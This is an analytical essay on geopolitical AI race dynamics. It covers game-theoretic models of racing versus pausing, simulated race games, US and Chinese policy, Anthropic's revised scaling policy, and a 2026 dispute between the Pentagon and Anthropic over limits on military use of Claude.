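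Researchers disagree widely about the likelihood. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and a group led by Zachary Burdette of RAND, an American research organisation, at the low end. Burdette's group titled its 2025 article "Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't". MAIM is more convincing as a warning about what governments might be tempted to do than as a plan for keeping the peace.

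### Taiwan as a weak point and a target

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss Taiwan mainly as a weakness in the chip supply. They note that many analysts see a double-digit chance of a Chinese invasion within a decade, and argue that an invasion would hurt Western AI much more than Chinese AI, possibly enough to give China a decisive advantage. They therefore want the United States and its allies to subsidise chip factories at home. Their forecast probably overstates how quickly the balance would change, since the United States already has far more AI chips than China.

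Their theory of sabotage includes chip factories among the places where insiders might do damage, and *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) names such factories as possible targets of a preventive strike. Most of the relevant factories are in Taiwan. China's government could therefore slow American AI without attacking American territory, and could describe its actions as an internal matter.

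A blockade would be a slow way to stop an AI project, however, because it would leave existing data centres running. China would have to act long before a rival came close to superintelligence, when the evidence of danger was weakest, and it would suffer enormous economic losses. An AI race seems more likely to worsen a crisis over Taiwan that had begun for other reasons. Rendall and colleagues argue only that a race would add to existing tensions and make a crisis in the strait more likely to end in war.

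Moving chip production out of Taiwan would make the United States less vulnerable, but it would take years. During that time, by the logic of preventive attack, Beijing would have a small additional reason to act early, while it could still hurt the United States by interrupting Taiwan's exports.

### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for a race to build AGI are also reasons to avoid one. For the sake of argument, they accept that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive.

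If both premises are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the project. The authors consider three ways the United States could avoid an attack and reject all three. China might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no rival to beat. The United States might conceal its project, but its buildings, electricity use and supply chains would probably reveal it. China might hold back because it expected to win the race, but then the race would be too close for either side to spare time for safety.

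The threat of Chinese spying makes the American position worse. If China could steal the American model, the project would speed up the rival it was meant to defeat, but security good enough to prevent theft would give China a stronger reason to attack.

The first premise also implies a higher risk of accidents. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in AI, because other states could keep up or intervene if progress were gradual. A sudden leap would leave researchers less time to learn how to control the system. If they did control it, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and the project might end the democracy it was meant to protect from China.

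This argument is strong against someone certain of both premises, but a government may only suspect that superintelligence would be decisive. Suppose leaders in Washington and Beijing each put the chance at 10%. That might be enough for Washington to race as insurance, but too little for Beijing to risk a war. At some levels of belief between disbelief and certainty, states might race without any of them attacking, though the danger of losing control would remain.

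Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer to hold back from racing, but only if it trusted its rival to do the same. In their example, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state does better by racing whatever the other does.

Another hypothetical example illustrates the role of trust. The United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers an equally bad outcome. It therefore goes ahead. An inspection agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse the decision, even if the technology were no safer.

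The authors expect inspections to be workable because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. Such a clear difference looks doubtful in 2026, when companies use coding agents to build their next models and sell similar agents to the public. Inspectors would have to learn how a company was using its systems, which is much more intrusive than checking that a special facility does not exist.

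Hendrycks and colleagues agree with Katzke and Futerman that an American Manhattan Project would provoke sabotage or war. They dismiss voluntary pauses because armed forces want the capabilities that a pause would forbid, and they expect governments to break treaties unless somebody threatens force. Katzke and Futerman trust verification more. Both proposals involve inspections, so the two sides disagree mainly about what would make a government accept them and what would happen if it cheated.

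Rendall and colleagues add that the United States could lose a race it had started. They question the claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that a healthy American lead could allow time for safety work. That would require China to refrain from attacking and the American government to want to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration wants to.

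They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They cite research by Ó hÉigeartaigh that traces this claim almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States, and they warn that it could become true if Beijing responds to it. The evidence on Chinese intentions is mixed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* notes that in 2025 the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Foreign governments may not distinguish a company's plan from the Chinese government's.

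Rendall and colleagues recommend that a country tell its rivals if it discovers how to align advanced AI, because it too would suffer if they lost control of theirs. It can do this without an agreement. Similarly, during the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### When would a state prefer to pause?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses a formal model to test the idea of a trust dilemma. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A state that pauses is slower but takes full precautions, so its victory is always safe. Winning safely is worth 1, and in the harshest version of the model a safe victory for the rival is worth 0. A disaster is worth −C to both states, whoever causes it. Unlike the 2013 race model, this model allows a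 disaster to be worse than losing.

Suppose the states are equally capable, and the model's measure of uncertainty is at its lowest illustrated value, 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A state that races alone raises its chance of winning to 82%, so racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) to it. This is below 0.5 if C is above 1.59. Each state would then rather pause, provided that its rival pauses too. These are the payoffs to one state when C is 2:

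| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state pauses | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| This state races | 0.45 | 0.13 |

A state that expects its rival to race should race as well. It would pause regardless of what its rival did only if C were above 8.86. When C is between 1.59 and 8.86, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and which one results depends on what each state expects the other to do.

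The outcome changes if one state is ahead. With a lead of 0.2, the paper's formulas give these thresholds for C:

| | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Leader | Always | 1.35 |
| Laggard | 3.56 | 16.4 |

When C is below 1.35, both states race. Between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses, but the laggard tries to overtake it and succeeds 38% of the time. The overall chance of disaster is then about 6%, compared with 15% if both race. Above 3.56, both pause without needing to trust each other. In this model, a clear lead therefore makes a pause easier to reach, as supporters of chip controls would hope, provided the laggard also fears disaster.

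Greater uncertainty also helps, because it makes racing a less reliable way to win. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds for equal states, from 1.59 to 0.76 and from 8.86 to 2.16.

Technical progress on safety can make a mutual pause harder to reach. Suppose researchers cut the risk posed by a racing state's victory from 15% to 5% without slowing the state down. Equal states would then agree to pause only if C were above 6.77, rather than 1.59. If C were 5, the advance would rule out a mutual pause and leave both states racing with a 5% risk. That is an improvement if they would have raced anyway, but not if they would have paused.

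The word "pause" is misleading here because a state that pauses in the model keeps developing AI carefully and can still win. A real moratorium would prevent either side from winning the prize, so it would be harder to persuade a government that wanted the prize to agree to one.

The paper concludes that conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because fear of losing control is growing. It cites opinion polls, warnings from scientists, and the safety summits and institutes of 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows concern, but it doesn't establish how highly the American or Chinese government rates C. Some of the polling comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence and employs two of the paper's authors.

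Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion by assuming that the race is under way and the rival will not stop. In a simplified example, whoever deploys the AI has a 15% chance of causing a disaster worth −100 to each side. Deploying first and safely is worth 10, and coming second is worth 0. Deploying first therefore has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, while waiting and letting the rival deploy has an expected value of −15. The state deploys, even though it expects to be worse off than if neither side had.

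The size of the disaster doesn't affect this choice. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 100, each option would become worse by the same amount, and deploying first would still be better by 8.5. Tan calls the conditions under which states rush to deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". The region grows as the disaster becomes worse, because deployment leads to an expected loss in more cases while the incentive to be first stays the same. He also expects smaller accidents to be weak warnings, because they don't reduce the benefit of winning.

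Tan proposes sharing the winner's gains or making whoever deploys unsafe AI liable for the harm. In Tan's example, a first mover that had to give its rival half of its gains would have no reason to hurry. Like the windfall clause, either rule would be hard to enforce between states.

The two models differ because of an assumption about politics. Holding back can prevent a disaster only if the rival might hold back too, or if the careful state might still win. A government that believes its rival will not stop will race no matter how much it fears a disaster. Evidence that the rival could stop may therefore do more to prevent a race than another warning about how bad a disaster would be.

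### Promising not to exploit a lead

A leading state might prevent an attack by convincing its rivals that it would not use AI to subjugate them. Patell and Guest, of the research organisations GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, study how the United States could make such a promise believable. In their model, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

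Spending a large sum in advance doesn't show that a leading state is peaceful. An aggressive leader would spend it too, because it has even more to gain from avoiding an attack, and money already spent wouldn't affect its later decision about whether to exploit its advantage. A penalty that the leader suffers only if it breaks its promise can work, but it must be at least as large as the gain from domination. Ordinary penalties, such as a damaged reputation, would probably be too small for a state that no longer needed anyone's goodwill.

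A more aggressive president may also succeed a sincere one. If the promise would not bind that successor, and the chance of one coming to power is above c/V (20% with the earlier figures), the rival should still attack. The promise gives the rival little reassurance because the country making it elects a president every four years.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States combine several modest measures. Congress could require consultation before any first strike and close loopholes that let presidents withhold information about covert action. The Department of Defense could allow more oversight of secret AI weapons programmes. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. This last measure would make alignment training part of diplomacy, but foreign governments would struggle to check that nobody had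 later removed the rule.

A promise that AI systems would refuse to violate another country's sovereignty would also require a position on whether helping to defend Taiwan violates China's sovereignty, and no position would satisfy both governments.

A more ambitious proposal is to keep many of the leader's AI chips in a country that it does not control. The leader could use them over the internet, but the host could seize or destroy them if the leader broke its promise. The threat would be credible only if the leader could not capture the chips first. Patell and Guest admit that Washington is very unlikely to accept this today.

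Defenders of MAIM are more pessimistic about promises. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja wrote in 2025 that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest agree that a promise would be very hard to believe if an attack that threatened other states' survival seemed certain to succeed. But rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it and whether it would be used against them. Reassurance only has to bring the combined probability of all three below the point at which war seems worthwhile. If a rival would attack at 20% and its estimate is 25%, even weak measures could prevent an attack.

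### Evidence from simulated races

Since no state has yet faced this decision, researchers have also used games to study it. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours, and describe them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop "radically transformative" AI.

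A race usually developed, and companies tended to side with their own governments. Companies stressed safety when speaking to governments but often neglected it internally. Espionage was common, and teams often reached transformative AI at the same time. When one bloc was about to win, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI. This is the preventive attack the theory predicts, though it came at the end of a race, when the danger was obvious.

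Taiwan came up often but did not determine the outcome. Players sometimes used force there earlier in the game, and the resulting chip shortages slowed AI progress without stopping it. They also made relations between the teams less stable. The slowdown fits the estimates of compute after a cut in chip supply but does not independently confirm them, because the designers decided how much a shortage would slow development.

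Good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that the best outcomes often depended on an agreement that let both democratic and non-democratic governments keep their autonomy, which is close to the promise Patell and Guest recommend. Such agreements were hard to reach and even harder to trust, because players often deceived one another even after signing. Cooperation on safety usually happened only when governments imposed it.

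These findings can help identify ways a plan might fail, but they are weak evidence of how likely any outcome is. The designers built the game around a race and wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it is unsurprising that races and catastrophes occurred. The findings come from structured interviews in which three senior facilitators recalled the games, and readers cannot tell from words such as "often" how many of the 43 games ended in an attack. Players also risk nothing by starting an imaginary war. Katzke and Futerman cite the game to support their claim that a losing state might attack, but it strengthens that claim only slightly because it relies on many of the same assumptions.

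Repeated games could provide better evidence if researchers varied one condition at a time, as Lamparth and colleagues did in their game about the Taiwan Strait. For example, researchers could allow inspections in a randomly chosen half of the games and compare how often the losing side attacked. The results would only show how people behave in a game, but they would test whether inspections make players less likely to attack.

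## Competition with China as an argument in AI law and company safety policies, 2025–2026

From early 2025, American officials and companies often gave competition as a reason to loosen or refuse safety rules. Some meant competition with China, and some meant with other companies. The difference matters because a US law could slow every American developer at once but would not bind developers in China.

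### Policy in Washington and Google's weapons pledge

In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped that promise on February 4, 2025, and instead promised human oversight and respect for international law. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another executive, cited a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that democracies should lead.

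The change let Google compete for work it had ruled out. That July the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, though the awards do not show that any Google model went into a weapon. Google cited rivalry between states, but a commercial motive explains the change just as well. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses a year before Google's change, so Google risked leaving a large customer to its competitors.

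A week after Google's announcement, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (The Washington Times, 2025). He also warned against working with "hostile foreign adversaries" on AI (Stancy, 2025, *'Deregulatory flavor'*). But he conceded that not all safety concerns "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*).

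The Associated Press (2025) reported that more than 60 countries signed the summit's joint statement but the United States did not. China was among the signatories. The statement was not binding, so the American refusal removed no safeguard. Trump had already made a more important change on his first day in office, when he revoked a Biden order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results.

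The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, so a state with strict rules could lose money. But the plan also supported research on understanding and controlling AI systems, government tests of frontier models for cyber and biological risks, and screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. The administration evidently did not think every safety measure would help China, and it kept measures it could also justify as national defence.

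Companies had encouraged the language of a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's submission to the US AI Action Plan, which warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In the same submission, OpenAI asked the federal government to shield developers from state AI laws. The warning may have been sincere, but OpenAI stood to gain from it whether or not China was close to overtaking the US.

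Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, which supporters said the United States needed to avoid losing to China. The House passed the ban in May, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025, which said that to win the race, American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Another reason given in the order was that companies would face 50 different sets of rules, a concern that does not depend on competition with China.

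The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding, but it could not repeal those laws. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor had signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, later in December 2025, after the order. The competition argument was much more effective at preventing federal rules than at removing state ones.

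### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, had more to do with rivalry between companies than with China. The original 2023 version defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment.

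Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reported. In a statement to Business Insider, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

The announcement by Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller, partly technical explanation. Test results often did not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. This uncertainty left Anthropic with a weak case for persuading governments and competitors to act.

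The second reason was an "anti-regulatory political climate", and the third was that some safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to implement alone. For example, a RAND report had found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, argues that a pause by one developer alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. This argument is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company that earns money by continuing. The policy acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before the promise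 had required it to do so.

Anthropic removed no existing safeguards. It said it would keep or improve its protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, and it added regular public risk reports, some with outside review. But outsiders could no longer rely as much on its future restraint. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in the newsletter thezvi, many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and some concluded that such promises from any AI lab are worthless.

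Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving models powerful enough to automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

- If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

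The first commitment follows the logic of the 2013 race model, in which a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Under the second, Anthropic cooperates if its competitors do. Neither commitment applies in a close race where one competitor is careless, the situation that worries race theorists most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to.

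These commitments do not mention China, but "every competitor" would include a Chinese laboratory with a sufficiently powerful model, so an American law alone might not satisfy the second condition. Rivalry between states also affected the policy indirectly. Anthropic had hoped that governments would eventually require all developers to take precautions, and it blamed the lack of federal progress partly on a shift towards "AI competitiveness and economic growth".

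Politics can also change how much technical protection a model needs under the policy. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most powerful models secure them against the strongest attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. If China and the United States both joined a regime that worked, their developers would not need to treat one another as threats, and each company could meet the recommendation with less security than it needs now.

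### What safety rules would cost

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this belief rests on three false promises: a lasting lead, faster innovation and better national security.

On the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. These figures are from Stanford's AI Index, which compared scores on a website where people vote for the better of two answers. If a lead disappears that quickly, giving up safety rules to get one is a bad trade. But these votes are a narrow measure, and two models with similar scores can differ greatly in hacking or research ability. A supporter of the race could also reply that a short lead is especially easy to lose to a slow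 approval process.

Abiri's case that regulation helps innovation is weaker. He relies heavily on environmental law, arguing that emission standards helped to create Tesla and BYD. Those standards gave people a reason to buy electric cars, but a test for bioweapon risks creates no comparable market. He also says that investment flows towards regulated markets, which is hard to reconcile with the United States having most of the world's AI compute and few federal AI rules.

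His security argument holds even if regulation has drawbacks. He says deregulation would make information warfare easier in the near term, then spread bioweapon capabilities, and in the long run lead states to deploy AI they could not control. An American company's unsafe model can harm Americans even if the United States is ahead, so a government has to weigh the risk of falling behind against the risk from its own developers.

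The blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate the cost of safety rules in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, late 2025). He considered SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar federal proposal, which mostly require developers to publish their safety policies, test for catastrophic risks, report what they find and protect whistleblowers.

His calculation started from the annual budgets of two nonprofits that test AI models, which he put at $5 million for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research. He assumed similar work would cost a large company $25 million. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staffing and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1% overall. He added another 1% for rules that campaigners might seek next,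 such as outside audits and devices that report a chip's location.

Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, which he considered worth one to two years. If rules made training 2% more expensive, the advantage would fall to 10/1.02, or about 9.8 times. His figures can also give a rough estimate of the time lost, on the assumption that each doubling of the compute lead is worth the same number of months:

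| Added cost of training | US compute advantage | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 times | 3–6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 15–30 days |
| 100% | 5 times | 4–7 months |

Even if Alexander's estimate were five times too low, the rules would delay the United States by a month at most. He contrasted this with a projection that allowing advanced chip sales to China would cut the American advantage in newly added compute to about twofold. He found it inconsistent that some opponents of safety rules supported those sales.

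He also thought safety rules might extend America's lead over China. Better security would make it harder for China to steal models, and tracking chips would make them harder to smuggle. A modest rule might also prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher regulation. He was more worried about laws like Colorado's, which he said would burden schools, hospitals and small firms that use AI. He thought China hoped to win by putting AI to practical use, and that such laws would slow Americans in doing the same.

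The best reply comes from the writer Rohit Krishnan in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He accepts most of Alexander's facts but thinks direct costs are a poor measure of how compliance affects an organisation. Roughly 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, but he argues that the department slows the company by far more than that. Rules also tend to accumulate and may put off the young researchers whom laboratories want to hire.

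In the discussion on Strange Loop Canon, Alexander answered that he had multiplied the direct cost by ten to cover this kind of friction, so Krishnan was counting it twice. Krishnan replied that friction limited how fast an organisation could move and was not like a tax.

Alexander and Krishnan disagree mainly about whether a rule costs money or causes delay. Spending more cannot recover a month lost waiting for approval. Suppose a developer releases three models a year and a rule delays each by a month. If work on the next model continues during the wait, the developer stays one month behind its original schedule. If work stops, it loses three months a year, and a one-year lead over a rival with no such delays is gone in four years. Krishnan's objection is therefore serious for a licensing system that halts development, but much less serious for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. One reader pointed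 out that leading laboratories already did almost everything on Alexander's list voluntarily, which suggests that the laws would cost little but also have less effect on what laboratories do.

Alexander and Abiri both reject the competition argument, but for nearly opposite reasons. Alexander thinks the American lead in compute is too large for light rules to affect it, while Abiri thinks leads in model performance are too brief to matter much. Both could be right, because a country with far fewer chips can copy, steal or rediscover methods that others paid to develop. In that case, better security would probably do more to preserve the American lead than dropping safety tests would.

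### Rules in China and proposals in Congress

China has continued to regulate AI while trying to catch up. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow binding national rules. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Official guidance from 2024 calls for providers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and for the service to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of those sampled. The internet regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

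China's AI rules are an imperfect comparison for the American debate. Many of them exist to control political speech, and the 2023 measures exempt research and products that companies do not offer to the public, so a laboratory could build a dangerous model for internal use without triggering them. But DeepSeek and Alibaba became strong competitors under these rules, which shows that a government can require tests before release and still have a competitive AI industry. The rules are also evidence against the claim that Chinese developers face no restraints and that American developers must match that freedom.

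Moonshot, a Chinese developer, offers an example more directly related to catastrophic risk. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Limiting what the model learns is a sensible precaution because Moonshot planned to let anyone download it, and people who download a model can often remove its trained refusals.

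The precaution was partial, since 81% is far above the 33% that the previous Kimi model scored. But Moonshot accepted a weaker product on one measure while competing with American and Chinese rivals. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro still led a general ranking of freely downloadable models. Moonshot's decision shows that competition left room for some restraint, though not that other companies would do the same.

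By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the newsletter Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so they take the opposite approach to Trump's 2025 order.

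- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for harm to outsiders from their models' unintended actions and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

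Alexander's estimate covers much lighter rules than these. Requiring prior approval could cause the delays that concern Krishnan, and limiting the growth of capabilities would deliberately give up some of the lead. None of the proposals is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. In September, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described Congress as divided and significant safety legislation as unlikely before a major incident.

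### Would the laboratories slow down together?

Leading developers have said they would slow down if others did. Around the time of Anthropic's February revision, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and Hassabis suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' help, according to Semafor. Under its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

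In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei called for developers to slow the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up. He blamed commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Hassabis and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed the idea within nine hours.

In the first firm commitment, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators offices, badges, laptops and access similar to an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This was much more modest than a slowdown, because evaluators could help verify an agreement to slow down but would not themselves slow development. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation and listed Anthropic's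 voluntary steps.

Amodei also wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. Trump rejected even this limited slowdown. A day after the essay appeared, he told reporters that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). David Sacks, a former Trump adviser on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, their proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain.

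Critics of the industry share some of this suspicion. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A slowdown that froze the companies' positions would benefit the leader. That is a good reason for someone else to set the terms, but it isn't evidence that the danger is invented.

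In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but questions the limit Amodei set. Bauschard argues that Amodei does not explain how a small advantage in models would become military domination, or why models should matter more than factories, energy and alliances. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. China has already described the proposal as a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. A plan for the United States to slow down without giving up its lead offers China little unless China gets something in return.

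Amodei proposed several agreements with China. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require both countries to test models before release. The hardest would set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He argued that neither side would lose much strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". That is true only if both slow down by similar amounts and each can check on the other, so the speed limit would require the most trust, although it would also reduce race pressure the most.

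## Two disputes between the US government and Anthropic, 2026

While Congress debated new AI laws in 2026, the Trump administration twice used existing powers to contest Anthropic's decisions about its models. In February the Pentagon punished the company for refusing to lift two limits on how the armed forces could use its model Claude. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two most capable models. The government wanted fewer restrictions in the first dispute and more in the second. Officials normally use these powers against foreign threats, but both times they used them against an American company.

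### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a special version called Claude Gov. Anthropic allowed them to do some things it forbids ordinary customers, including offensive hacking, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But its terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

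For more than a year, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company one of its four large AI contracts. That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense (now called the secretary of war), required similar wording in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two limits.

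Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Amodei told the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough to address surveillance, because AI makes possible forms of it that lawmakers had not anticipated. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

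The Pentagon held that officials, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces operate within the law. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission if it needed an exception to either limit. A commander under attack could hardly wait for that call. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) said a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

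### The penalties

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause development the same day, apparently for unrelated reasons. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", then gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that national security depends on it.

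Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could do business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3, and that week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

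Hegseth's ban on contractors was potentially the most damaging penalty. The big cloud companies that run Claude for customers also sell to the Pentagon, so a strict reading of the ban could have cut Anthropic off from them. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns.

The government did not behave as though it feared sabotage. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, according to news reports cited by the district court, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, an Anthropic model capable of hacking. An agency might want Anthropic's help finding software flaws without wanting Claude inside its weapons systems, but that doesn't explain why the Pentagon was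 still trying to sign a contract with a company it had just called an unacceptable threat.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. A district court in California heard the challenge over a 2010 law on military purchasing, along with challenges to Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Anthropic took its challenge over the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (*Brief of Petitioner*, 2026). Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, described the 2018 act as rarely used and noted that the Pentagon could have ended its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary purchasing rules.

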